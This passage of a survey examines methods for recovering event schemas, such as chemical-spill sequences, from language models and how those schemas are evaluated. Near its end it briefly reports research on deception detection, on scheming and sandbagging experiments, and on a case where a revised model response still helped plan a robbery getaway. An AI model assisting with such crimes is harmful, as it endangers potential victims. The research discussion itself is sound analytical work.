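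An average score of 0.5 can mean that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on both questions, or 0.5 on both. Only the separate answers distinguish these cases, so an analyst should keep them. INCSCHEMA's thresholds are also lenient. A pair needs a score above 0.2 on the start and end questions and above 0.7 on duration, so a weak preference can be enough to produce an arrow.

### Newer models and the same fault

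Li and colleagues used a model from 2022, and other models may have the opposite bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias towards "no" across several models and tasks in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Averaging over each question and its reversed version removes a bias in either direction if the bias is equally strong for both versions.

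A model's accuracy may depend on whether a question uses "before" or "after". *ChronoSense* (2025) had models judge statements about the order of events as true or false. Phi-3-mini, a small model, was right on 76% of the "before" statements and 57% of the "after" statements, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did slightly better on "after" (96%) than on "before" (91%). These differences are a reason to vary the word as well as the order of the events, as INCSCHEMA does.

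Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, had the model deal with contradictions in its own answers. The model writes the opposite question, answers it, and then answers the original question with both in view. On one test built from groups of mutually exclusive questions about the order of events, GPT-4o got at least one answer wrong in 20.1% of groups when asked directly and in 8.0% with this method. The measure also counts groups where the wrong answers are consistent with each other, so it does not isolate contradictions. The improved answers are useful for a schema, but the model has already reconciled them, so an analyst studying what it expects would also want the first answers.

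The most recent comparison, *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026), gave five models 360 short narratives and asked for the relation between every two events, in both directions. One model produced almost no usable output. Among the other four, the answers for the two directions contradicted each other in 0.3% of pairs for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 37.6% for Qwen3.7-Flash. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was sensitive to the order in which the prompt listed the events, and was right on fewer than 40% of the before-and-after pairs it answered when the later event came first. All of the models almost always missed overlaps, so an overlap such as a leak that continues into the evacuation will probably remain hard to recover even with better questions.

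### Removing loops

Even when the answer for each pair is sensible, the arrows together can form a loop, as they can with majority counts over generated accounts. INCSCHEMA has a procedure for removing such loops.

The aim is to put the events in a single line so that as little as possible has to be deleted. Finding the best line is computationally hard in general, so Li and colleagues use a shortcut:

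1. Events with no arrow leaving them go to the end of the line, and events with no arrow arriving go to the front.
2. If only loops remain, the event with the largest total weight of outgoing arrows minus incoming arrows goes next at the front.
3. These steps repeat until every event has a place, and INCSCHEMA deletes the arrows that point backwards.

Suppose the scores are 0.8 for alarm to valve, 0.6 for valve to evacuation and 0.4 for evacuation to alarm. The alarm has a difference of 0.4 and the other two events have −0.2 each, so the alarm goes first. The order becomes alarm, valve, evacuation, and the shortcut removes the arrow from evacuation to alarm. That arrow is the weakest here, but the shortcut does not always remove the weakest one. If the scores for the same three arrows are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.55, the alarm again goes first and the shortcut removes the 0.55 arrow, although removing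 the 0.5 arrow would have been enough to break the cycle.

INCSCHEMA finally removes arrows that other arrows already imply. If the alarm comes before the valve and the valve before the evacuation, an arrow from the alarm to the evacuation is redundant.

A graph without loops could describe a real spill, but its arrows may still be wrong. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash hardly ever contradicted itself, yet it was wrong on about a quarter of the relations it gave. When Sakhawat and colleagues forced each model's answers into a consistent timeline, accuracy on the pairs the model had answered changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. They had written an answer key for their narratives, but there is none for a question about spills in general. A deleted loop may have been the only sign that the model had no settled expectation about the order, so it helps to record which arrows the procedure removed.

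### Plain sentences and named roles

A simpler form is enough when a person uses a model's answers as a first draft. Gunjal and Durrett (2023), in *Drafting Event Schemas using Language Models*, asked models for ten things that happen before, during and after a natural disaster, a disease outbreak and four other kinds of event. They call the resulting lists of sentences light schemas. GPT-3.5 could answer in one go, while the smaller Flan-T5 did better with separate questions for before, during and after.

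A light schema does not mark which events exclude each other. For an international conflict, GPT-3.5 listed both a possible escalation and a possible peaceful end. A reader understands these as alternatives, but a program that treats the list as a sequence would predict both.

Different questions bring out different events. Gunjal and Durrett added two prompts that asked about causes, took three answers to each of the three prompts, and pooled everything. This raised the number of events per topic from 15–30 to 127–215. The pooled lists covered more of the events in human-written schemas, but also contained more redundant or incorrect ones. An event may therefore be missing from one list only because of the question asked. Li and colleagues met a similar problem when GPT-3 gave different schemas for buying a computer mouse, some describing an online purchase and others a purchase in a shop.

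An older version of GPT-3, without the later training to follow instructions, often failed to give Gunjal and Durrett the events they asked for. It wrote that one should know the risks and make a plan when asked what happens before a natural disaster, and advised staying calm when asked what happens during one. It was continuing the prompt in the style of a safety leaflet. Newer models answer with events, but they may still draw on the same kind of leaflet.

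None of these schemas records whether the same participant appears in different events. In INCSCHEMA, only the wording of the descriptions can show whether the person who closes the valve also raised the alarm. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Harvesting Event Schemas from Large Language Models*, concentrated on participants and did not cover relations between events. They gave the openly available model BLOOM a passage and worked examples, and had it name the type of event and the roles involved. For a report of deaths in an attack, it might give the type "die" and the roles agent, attacker, instrument and victim.

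They generated several answers per passage and scored each role in three ways. Salience is high if a role is frequent for this passage but rare elsewhere, so "victim" beats "person". Reliability is high if the role keeps appearing alongside other roles in the answers. Consistency measures how close the named event type is in meaning to the passage. The combined score is

$$\text{score}=(\lambda_1\cdot\text{salience}+\lambda_2\cdot\text{reliability})\times\text{consistency},$$

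where the two weights are settings. Because consistency multiplies the rest, a frequent role still fails if the model has misread the event. Tang and colleagues then grouped similar results, so that "die" and "decease" became one type with the roles of both.

For a spill, this could add the substance, container, site and operator to INCSCHEMA's steps. However, the roles depend on the passages as well as the model, and the scoring discarded some roles that BLOOM had correctly generated and human experts had included. The results also mixed general and specific roles, such as "person" alongside "doctor" and "patient".

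### Asking repeatedly what could follow

INCSCHEMA's questions are about a kind of event in general. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, start from a particular piece of advice that a model has given a user, and ask a model what could happen if the user followed it.

The model searches level by level, naming events that could follow from the advice, then events that could follow from each of those, and so on. It labels every event as low, medium or high in likelihood and in severity, and says whether it would occur within days, months or years. The result is a graph in which several earlier events can lead to the same later one. The search stops at a set depth or when every event on the newest level has a low likelihood. The method then selects the most likely and most severe events, predicts how they would affect particular groups of people, and gives these predictions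 to the model that gave the advice, which then revises it.

In the spill, the question could start from the advice to keep the plant running during a small leak. This fixes both the action and the size of the leak, which generated accounts seldom do, so it comes closer to isolating the action's effects. But the likelihood labels have no numerical meaning, and each one assumes that the earlier events in its chain have happened. If "high" meant 80%, a chain of four such events would have a probability of only 41%. Ranking events partly by severity also favours bad outcomes, which helps when searching for risks but would distort a schema of typical spills.

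Sun and colleagues tested the method on three collections of safety prompts, with GPT-4o judging which of two responses was better. One baseline was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model discuss the answer. The revised responses of the model Vicuna beat this baseline in 92%, 76% and 54% of cases. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the responses and predicted the consequences, the win rates were 99%, 61% and 50%. The method did worst on the collection that surrounds requests with long, misleading stories. Sun and colleagues also had Sonnet 3.5 generate 100 indirectly harmful prompts, which a human annotator checked. They report an improvement of over 20% in recognising such prompts.

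These results show that predicted consequences can improve a response. The judge did not check whether the predictions were accurate, or whether the model would have made them in another context. Sun and colleagues found that 71.6% of the errors they noticed in the predicted sequences concerned cause and effect, but this figure does not show how often the predicted events were wrong.

To compare the predictions with real events, the researchers described the plan behind the Volkswagen emissions scandal without names or dates. The search predicted an investigation and a public outcry, and the revised response advised against the plan. This is weak evidence of foresight, because a model could recognise such a well-known case even without the names.

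In another of their cases, a user planning a robbery asked how long to make the getaway driver wait. Sun and colleagues judged the predicted consequences reasonable, and the model had them in its prompt when it revised its response. The revised response urged the user to reconsider but still answered the question, even though the predicted consequences were a reason not to.

### One step, asked about and written about

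Asking a model how a spill typically unfolds elicits a statement about what is typical, while giving it a story or report to complete elicits an account of a spill. The statement and the account can differ even if the model's expectations stay the same.

Suppose an analyst asks a model ten times for the main events in a chemical spill, and nine of the lists include "the company notifies the authorities" straight after the alarm. In 60 accounts of a spill by the same model, the company notifies the authorities in 18, and the authorities hear of the leak from residents in 12. The other 30 leave the matter open. In this invented example, the 90% in the lists and the 30% in the accounts need not contradict each other, because the company may have notified the authorities in those 30 accounts too.

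The 30 accounts that don't say how the authorities learned of the leak may leave out the company's notification because it is assumed, just as a restaurant story may leave out that the customer sat down. To find out, the analyst can show the model each of these accounts again and ask how the authorities learned of the leak. If the model answers "from the company" in 25 cases, the total rises to 43 of 60, or 72%.

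It is also possible that the lists describe the emergency plan rather than what the model expects to happen. The rules require notification, and a question about main events may prompt the model to state the rule, much as the older GPT-3 answered with safety advice. The analyst could test this by asking the model how many companies report a leak within the hour. If it answers about half, its lists were a poor guide to what it expects companies to do. The model may have included residents in the 12 accounts because a neighbour who notices a smell makes a better opening than a phone call from the plant.

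Direct questions can also create relations that the accounts lack. In the 20 invented accounts of the previous section, an evacuation and a polluted river never occurred together. INCSCHEMA would still query the model about which starts first, and any clear preference in the answers could become an arrow in the schema. Before relying on that arrow, the analyst should ask whether the two events normally occur in the same spill.

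The question about the accounts that don't mention a call to the authorities has a similar weakness, because the model may answer with what the emergency plan prescribes. A less suggestive test is to have the model continue each account until an inspector reads the plant's log for that day, and check whether a call appears in the log.

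## How recovered schemas compare with human schemas and recorded events

A schema can be free of loops and contradictions and still describe chemical spills badly. To check for this, researchers compare recovered schemas with reference schemas, or compare what a model writes and predicts with records of real events. Most comparisons with reference schemas date from 2022 and 2023 and used GPT-3 family models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, though the difficulties with scoring remain.

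### What the scores count

Suppose a reference schema for a chemical spill has ten events and a recovered schema has eight, five of which match events in the reference. Recall, or coverage, is the share of reference events that the recovered schema contains, here 5/10 or 50%. Precision is the share of recovered events that match the reference, here 5/8 or 62.5%. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.56.$$

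The three unmatched events lower precision even if they are a normal part of spills and the reference omits them. Gunjal and Durrett concentrated on recall for this reason. But a schema can raise its recall by listing more events, so a recall figure means little unless we know how many events the schema lists.

Last-event prediction checks only how a schema ends. If the reference ends with an inquiry, a schema passes as long as its top candidate for the final event is an inquiry, even if all its earlier events are wrong.

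### GPT-3 against the LDC schemas

Dror and colleagues compared their schemas with reference schemas that annotators at the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) had written for 84 kinds of complex event, from farming to cyber attacks. They counted matches in two ways, one requiring the same verb and the other also accepting synonyms. The supervised system in the table comes from *The Future is not One-dimensional* and learned from collected documents.

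| Schemas | Reference events covered | Last events predicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, same verb | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, synonyms allowed | 29.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-3, same verb | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-3, synonyms allowed | 37.8% | 63.1% |
| Supervised system | 54.8% | 52.0% |
| Human-written | not given | 20.5% |

GPT-3 seems to do worse than the supervised system on coverage and better on last events, but the table doesn't show which method is better because the two are scored differently. The supervised system assigns every event a type from a fixed list and gets credit for the right type, while GPT-3 is scored on verbs. "The tank burst" and "the pipe cracked" might both have the type "damage" and so match, but a comparison of verbs could treat them as different events. Dror and colleagues point out that predicting a type is much easier than predicting a verb, because there are fewer options.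 However, GPT-3's task is also made easier by allowing synonyms, which alone raised its last-event score by 27 percentage points.

The human-written schemas score lowest in the comparison on predicting the last event, even though coverage is measured against human-written schemas. A schema can evidently describe a situation well without predicting its last event well.

GPT-3's schemas also contained an average of 26 events that were not in the reference. Dror and colleagues saw these as possible additions, but coverage doesn't count them, so the scores don't measure how many were sensible.

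### Losses in extraction

Low coverage could mean that GPT-3 did not write about the reference events, or that the extraction tools missed them. To distinguish these explanations, one author had GPT-3 write three texts for each of ten LDC scenarios and extracted the events by hand. The resulting schemas covered 68% of the reference events when averaged by scenario (macro-average) and 74% when all events were pooled (micro-average). They also included 6.5 relevant events per scenario that the references lacked.

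This suggests that the texts contained many events that the tools failed to extract, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The hand extraction used text-davinci-002 and covered ten scenarios, while the main experiment used a different version of GPT-3 and covered 84. Human matching can also be more generous than a comparison of verbs. In the published example of an invasion, a single planning step counts as a match for two reference events. One person did all the extraction, knowing what the experiment was meant to show, and there was no second annotator to compare against. The experiment is good evidence that automatic extraction misses many events, but it does little to show how many.

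If a recovered spill schema contains no evacuation, an analyst should check the model's accounts before concluding that the model did not write about one. Reading even ten accounts would show whether many evacuations were lost in recovering the schema.

### What human judges thought

Dror and colleagues also had 11 volunteers compare GPT-3's schemas with human ones on 11 newsworthy topics, such as elections and disasters. Four people with experience of schema research had written the human schemas from general knowledge. Most topics had only two to five judges.

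The judges preferred GPT-3's schema on completeness for four topics and the human one for three, and were evenly split on the other four. Length may have influenced them. The human schemas tended to be shorter, so the researchers sometimes combined two, and some judges said they could recognise the machine's schema because it was longer.

The judges also marked individual events and relations as valid or invalid. Dror and colleagues report that 6.06% of events and 22.9% of relations in GPT-3's schemas were invalid, compared with 7.14% and 15.4% in the human ones. Their results for the individual topics give different averages across all 11 topics: 2.75% of events and 20.9% of relations for GPT-3, compared with 2.6% and 11.2% for the human schemas. Leaving out the topics with no invalid relations gives the published averages for relations. On either calculation, GPT-3's events were about as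 acceptable as the human ones, but its relations were worse.

### References that began as the system's own output

Li and colleagues tested INCSCHEMA, their method of asking many small questions, against two libraries of reference schemas. RESIN-11 covers 11 newsworthy scenarios, many of them attacks and disasters. Li and colleagues created the other library, ODIN, to add 18 more. They represented each event description as a vector, then matched recovered events one-to-one with reference events to maximize total similarity. They scored relations only between matched events.

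| References | Method | Event precision | Event recall | Event F1 | F1 for order | F1 for part-whole relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESIN-11 | Single request | 80.0% | 30.7% | 41.8% | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| RESIN-11 | INCSCHEMA | 39.7% | 49.3% | 41.7% | 13.5% | 38.9% |
| ODIN | Single request | 85.2% | 35.2% | 47.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| ODIN | INCSCHEMA | 45.1% | 72.1% | 53.3% | 28.1% | 48.5% |

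On RESIN-11, INCSCHEMA, which asks the model many questions, had almost the same event F1 as a single request for the whole graph. The single request gave a few events, most of which were in the reference. INCSCHEMA found more of the reference events but also gave many that were not in the reference. Its clear advantage was in part-whole relations. Both methods did badly on the order of events, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a model expects to happen next.

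INCSCHEMA's recall was higher on ODIN (72.1%) than on RESIN-11 (49.3%), but the ODIN references began as its own output. Annotators corrected that output using news reports, adding, removing, renaming and rearranging events, and linguists then examined the results. Any event the annotators left unchanged had a good chance of matching when the method was scored. People wrote the RESIN-11 schemas without using automatic results, and Li and colleagues give this as the reason for the lower scores there.

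The scenarios also differ, so the way people made the references may not explain the whole 23-point gap. But recall for the single request rose by only 4.5 points between the two libraries, which suggests harder scenarios in RESIN-11 are not the main explanation.

Correcting a draft takes less work than writing a schema from nothing, and researchers still build schemas this way. For *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of fault diagnosis, experts wrote fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, for three scenarios. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then drafted trees for the remaining scenarios, and experts reviewed them, bringing the total to 126. Reviewers can catch a wrong cause more easily than they can notice a missing one, so a model may score higher if it overlooks the same causes as the models that wrote the drafts.

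### When people disagree about the reference

Gunjal and Durrett had two independent sets of human-written schemas for the same six topics, so they could also measure how well people agreed. One set was RESIN-11, and they had written the other with collaborators. Average recall between the two human sets was 0.62 in one direction and 0.46 in the other. Against both sets together, GPT-3.5's lists had an average recall of 0.39, or 0.47 when the prompt included an example schema on another topic. When the prompt simply asked for the steps, as one of the prompts Dror and colleagues used did, average recall was only 0.17.

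The best of these averages roughly matches the lower of the two human figures. Another person's schema might therefore have scored no better than a recall of 0.47, so that score doesn't mean the model got more than half of the situation wrong. Pooling nine answers raised recall to between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on the topic and the reference set, but each pool contained well over a hundred events.

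These figures depend on an automatic judge of textual entailment, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Gunjal and Durrett counted two events as a match if either followed from the other. Three annotators reviewed each of 216 such matches, and the majority accepted only 55%. One disputed type of match paired "implementation of preventative measures" with people getting vaccinated. Gunjal and Durrett consider such matches reasonable when two schemas differ in detail, but accepting them raises recall. The annotators did not review pairs that the judge had rejected, so the check does not measure how many good matches the judge missed.

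More recent work has tested narrower skills. *SCOPE and SCION* scores the types of event and the roles in them, but not how a whole process unfolds. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (Koupaee, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the events from news articles and had it identify which caused which. When the model answered directly, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs) was 70.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 79.3% when several copies of the model discussed their answers, each told to focus on a different aspect, such as order or preconditions. The events were already in the prompt, so the test does not show whether the model would have thought of them.

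### Predicting recorded events with several actors

A reference schema describes what people think usually happens, whereas a recorded event can be used to test whether a model predicts what happened next in a particular case. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in October 2026, in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. Their setting resembles a chemical spill in some ways, although they did not use accident data. Several actors make their own decisions, the situation can change while any one of them waits, and the log records only part of what is going on.

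Their first source was the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and the orders take effect at the same time. The rules determine the next board from the current board and everyone's orders. The second source was Polymarket, where people bet on future events and the price of a share reflects the event's estimated chance of happening. The researchers turned the records into about 940,000 transitions from Diplomacy and 1.02 million from Polymarket, and compared the models on smaller test sets.

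In both settings, a model received the current situation and the action of one participant, the agent. In half of the tests it also received everybody else's actions. Without them, the model has to average over what the others might do, so it must predict both their choices and how the world responds. With them, it only has to predict the world's response. The table shows how often a model correctly predicted the entire next board in Diplomacy, and whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same on Polymarket.

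| Predictor | Diplomacy, all actions known | Diplomacy, only the agent's known | Polymarket, all actions known | Polymarket, only the agent's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, without further training | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the records | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Rule that every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% | not applicable | not applicable |
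| LightGBM, a conventional statistical model | not applicable | not applicable | 68.8% | 61.4% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned a good deal about how the game responds to orders, but hiding the other players' orders cut its score by more than two thirds. In the phases where armies move and fight, it was right 1.8% of the time, while the simple rule was right 1.9% of the time. The drop was smaller on Polymarket, partly because many of the test cases began with the agent placing an order large enough to move the price on its own.

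Predicting the whole board correctly is a strict test, but a more lenient score can hide the failure. When scored unit by unit, the same model reached an F1 of 84.3% without the other players' orders, only 2.8 points above the 81.5% reached by predicting that nothing on the board would change.

Larger models and longer histories helped little. GPT-6-Sol's Diplomacy score rose from 7.5% to 11.9% when it was also asked to predict the other players' behaviour. Ni and colleagues conclude that anticipating other actors' actions is the central open problem for such models.

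The errors also grew when a model built on its own predictions. After five steps, Qwen3-8B's unit-by-unit score was 94.1% when its input included everybody's orders at each step, and 55.4% when it included only the agent's.

Ni and colleagues then changed the agent's orders and used the rules of the game to work out what would have happened. In some cases the change made no difference to the next board, but the models still predicted one. This is like believing, in the control-room example, that the valve matters when it does not. Qwen3-8B made this mistake in 59.6% of these cases when it did not know the other players' orders, and in 29.4% when it did. GPT-6-Sol made it more often when it knew the other players' orders (83.3%) than when it did not (40.4%). An agent that planned inside the trained models or GPT-6-Sol, without knowing the others' orders, also succeeded more often in the simulated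 game than in the real one.

A model could write a sound general schema of a spill and still be unable to predict how a particular spill will go, because that depends on what the operator, the managers and the fire brigade each decide. Emergency crews may be easier to predict than Diplomacy players, however, because they follow published plans and usually want the same outcome, while Diplomacy players try to outguess each other.

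### Model-written accidents and accident records

Aviation allows a more direct comparison with real incidents. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) had three small models write incident reports with a given result, such as the crew declaring an emergency. Each report contained a narrative and a set of factors, including the weather, the phase of flight and any failed component. The researchers compared each generated report with 1,993 real ones that they had set aside. These came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others.

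They measured the Jaccard distance between two sets of factors $A$ and $B$,

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For each generated report they kept the distance to the most similar real one. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.80 when it had only the instructions, and 0.54 with three real reports of the same kind in the prompt. At 0.54, the shared factors make up 46% of all the different factors in the two reports. This was not significantly different from the results of algorithms that choose factors without using a language model.

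Most of the improvement here came from examples in the prompt, so it is poor evidence of what Llama knew beforehand. Comparing each scenario with only the closest of nearly two thousand reports is also lenient, because a scenario can resemble one unusual incident and still be untypical. Conversely, a realistic scenario scores badly if the reports include nothing like it, as Mascia and colleagues acknowledge. The distance doesn't test the sequence of events, because the factors have no order.

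Investigation findings would be a stricter standard than voluntary reports. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes two shipping accidents in which a model working alone named the wrong cause. In the first, a ship ran aground, and the model inferred a vague structural defect from the mention of a sudden impact and missed a hazard connected with the charts. In the second, a ship with an intoxicated crew had an explosion, and the model blamed alcohol vapours when the cause was propane gas. With records of similar accidents in the prompt, the model identified both causes correctly. In both cases it had inferred the wrong cause from a conspicuous detail, but two selected cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

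Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, covered more cases but did not score models on whether they found the official cause. They removed the conclusions from expert documents, including safety investigation reports, and had 15 models propose hypotheses from the remaining facts. Another model compared the sets of hypotheses in pairs, judging qualities such as breadth and grounding in the facts. The comparisons included an unlabelled reference set derived from the original document. On the safety investigations, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated higher than the reference set, at 1,722 to 1,674. The judge found its hypotheses more useful as a starting point, but they could still omit the cause that investigators identified.

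Zhong and colleagues deliberately avoided a single right answer, because the same facts can support several reasonable hypotheses. *CAMB* (2025) built fault trees from real repair cases on Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 aircraft, and there too the recorded path to a diagnosis is often only one of several valid ones.

Records and experts can also miss kinds of accident that have not happened yet. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) discusses the 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The helium release and the resulting pressure exceeded the range of accidents assumed in the risk models. If a language model had described that sequence in 2007, it would have been scored as an error against the experts' list.

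### A false belief, correctly recovered

Comparison with even a perfect reference would measure only how accurately a recovered schema describes real events. Suppose a model expects ten things to happen in a chemical spill, six of them true of real spills and four false. The reference lists ten true events, including those six. One method recovers the model's ten expectations exactly and scores 60% on both precision and recall. Another method recovers the six true expectations, misses the four false ones, and picks up three more of the reference's events from news articles in the prompt. It scores 100% on precision and 90% on recall.

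The second schema describes spills more accurately, but the first better represents the model's beliefs about them. The four events that lower the first schema's score may matter most to someone deciding whether to give the model control of a plant. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that the alarm will work every time, the analyst needs a method that recovers this mistake rather than correcting it.

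INCSCHEMA's news passages, which come from outside the model, slightly raised event precision on ODIN, from 41.6% to 45.1%, with little change in recall.

A high score does not prove belief either, because a model can match a reference by listing the steps of an emergency plan that it does not expect companies to follow.

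## Whether a recovered schema shows a belief

Suppose an analyst has recovered a spill schema from one model's accounts, the extraction made no mistakes, and in this schema the alarm always works. To conclude that the model believes alarms are reliable, the analyst needs an argument like this one:

1. Events that are frequent in a model's accounts reflect what the model expects to happen.
2. A stable expectation that guides many different outputs is a belief.
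3. So a schema built from the frequent events shows what the model believes.

Both premises are open to dispute, and even if both are true, they do not establish that the model holds a belief. Sixty accounts written for one prompt show at most an expectation under that prompt, but the premise about belief requires a stable expectation. The analyst has to check stability separately.

### What a frequent event reflects

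If an event appears often in a model's accounts of spills, the model by definition expects it in one sense, because sampling draws on the model's own probabilities (though a low temperature distorts them). But these are probabilities of words in a text, and they can differ from the model's expectations about actual spills when there is a reason to mention an event other than its likelihood.

News reports, which seldom cover minor spills, are an obvious case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts the chance of a fire in a spill at 5%, and expects newspapers to report 60% of spills with a fire and 4% of those without. The share of its news stories that contain a fire should then be

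$$\frac{0.05\times 0.60}{0.05\times 0.60+0.95\times 0.04}\approx 0.44.$$

If the same model writes entries for a plant's logbook, in which staff record every spill, the share with fires should be 5%. A single view produced both schemas, but an analyst who compares them might conclude that the model has no settled view about fires. The order of events should be less affected. If newspapers choose spills by which events happened, not by their order, stories and logbook entries with the same events should show them in the same order.

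Instructions distort accounts in the other direction, towards how a response ought to go. Some of this distortion may occur even without a request for instructions. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) compared a model's answers when asked for the average, the ideal and a sample of quantities such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. The sample was on the ideal side of the model's stated average in 24 of 36 categories, compared with about 18 expected by chance. A model might therefore state correctly that evacuations take an hour and still write accounts in which they take 20 minutes.

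We can't presume that someone writing fiction considers the events likely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes this point about actors and novelists, who knowingly say false things to an audience that knows they are fictional. Smith and colleagues want to identify cases in which a model deceives somebody, which requires knowing what the model believes. In one example, a prompt casts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. The model assures him that the documents are safe, but it also describes its posture and gaze between the lines of dialogue, as a story would. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they were likely to meet such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly rated them implausible.

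Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible prompt assigning a character can change what a model believes, instead of giving it a part to play. They gave Gemini a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) stating that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. When the prompt described a less plausible scenario, an instruction to stop role-playing almost always made Gemini identify itself correctly. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have a lasting effect either.

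If a model is prompted to play an operator who trusts his alarm, and the alarm works in every account, the schema may reflect only the role, or it may reflect a belief that the prompt created. The analyst can tell the model to drop the role and then ask how often alarms fail. If the answer still matches the accounts, that is evidence that the model wasn't merely playing a role. But the prompt may still have created the belief, so to find out what the model expects without the prompt, the analyst needs accounts that don't involve the character.

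### Missing and hedged accounts

A model may refuse to write some accounts, especially of attacks, which several schema studies include among their test topics. Smith and colleagues note that models differ widely in whether they reason about such a request or merely react to a trigger. Refusals may bias the sample as well as shrink it, because a model is presumably more willing to write about the emergency response to an attack than about its preparation. The recovered schema might then begin with the emergency call, and the analyst could mistake the model's reluctance for a lack of expectations about earlier events.

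The analyst can calculate how much the refusals could hide. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests, and 45 of the 60 accounts it does write include a warning that somebody ignored. That is 75% of the written accounts. If none of the missing accounts would have included a warning, the share among all 100 would be 45%, and if all of them would have, it would be 85%:

$$\frac{45}{100}\le p\le\frac{45+40}{100}.$$

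The analyst cannot narrow this range without making assumptions about the missing accounts. If a model refused two of 100 requests about a chemical spill, the range would be only two percentage points wide.

Extraction tools can also mishandle hedges. When an account says the attackers "may have had help", a tool might record the help as an event or leave it out. Converting hedges into probabilities is unreliable too, because models and people interpret the words differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood, and that larger models did not reliably correct this. A reader who takes a model's "unlikely" in the usual human sense may therefore underestimate the probability the model assigns to the word.

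Asking the model for a number avoids the hedges, but the number depends on the format of the question. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 gave probabilities for either one candidate answer or four. With four, its probabilities matched its success rate more closely on two sets of questions and less closely on another. Having the model judge accounts may work better than having it write them. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models are often better at recognising whether a sample fits a distribution than at producing one that does. An analyst could show the model pairs of spill accounts by other writers and ask which account in each pair is more typical.

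### Why a stable expectation may not be a belief

When we are unsure what someone believes, we can often find out by watching what they do. A manager who calls the alarm reliable but posts a guard beside the tank evidently has doubts. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. They argue that there is no strong distinction between an action and an utterance for a model that only converses. If such a model writes in one place that alarms work and in another that they fail, we have no separate action to show which it believes.

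The model's desires are also uncertain. We can usually assume that an animal wants food and safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does to get them. Researchers dispute which drives a language model has, if any, so two of the three parts are unknown. Smith and colleagues add that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's do, so changing the situation to test a belief may also change the belief.

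*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) raises a related objection in its review of experiments on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Many of these experiments place the model in an elaborate fictional company. The paper compares the model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising. The performance does not reveal the actor's own beliefs or desires, or predict what he will do offstage.

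The comparison with an improvising actor is a stronger argument against inferring a model's desires than against inferring its factual expectations. An actor who improvises a fire drill has to draw on something he knows about fire drills, even if he has no wish to take part in one. But he may have learned it from bad films and know that real drills are different. We could find out by asking him after the show. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that a model has a single identity behind its roles. If they are right, there may be no equivalent of the offstage actor to ask.

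### Belief as whatever predicts new outputs

The analyst can reply that "belief" can be an operational term for whatever stays stable in a model and predicts its new outputs, so none of this requires a theory of the model's mind. Smith and colleagues themselves use the term in a similar way. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict the system's behaviour. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) likewise says that a model "believes" a fact when it behaves as if it does. Even Summerfield and colleagues accept that such a use may be reasonable, but they object that the findings in many studies don't justify it.

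The operational definition is enough for an analyst's purposes, but it makes a claim about belief harder to establish, because the claim must now predict something that a simpler description would not. The model whose alarms always work might expect alarms to work in spills, or it might just write spill stories with working alarms. Both hypotheses predict a working alarm in the next story. They differ when the model drafts a plant's maintenance budget, or writes a program that decides whether to send somebody to check a tank while the alarm is silent. If the model budgets nothing for alarm repairs and its program treats silence as proof of safety, it has behaved as only the first hypothesis predicts.

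Summerfield and colleagues also call for control conditions. They criticise an experiment on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) in which models instructed to give wrong answers gave more of them, because this could simply show that models follow instructions. Similarly, if an analyst requests accounts of a spill at "a modern, well-equipped plant" and finds working alarms in them, the alarms could simply reflect the wording of the request. The control would be the same request without "modern, well-equipped".

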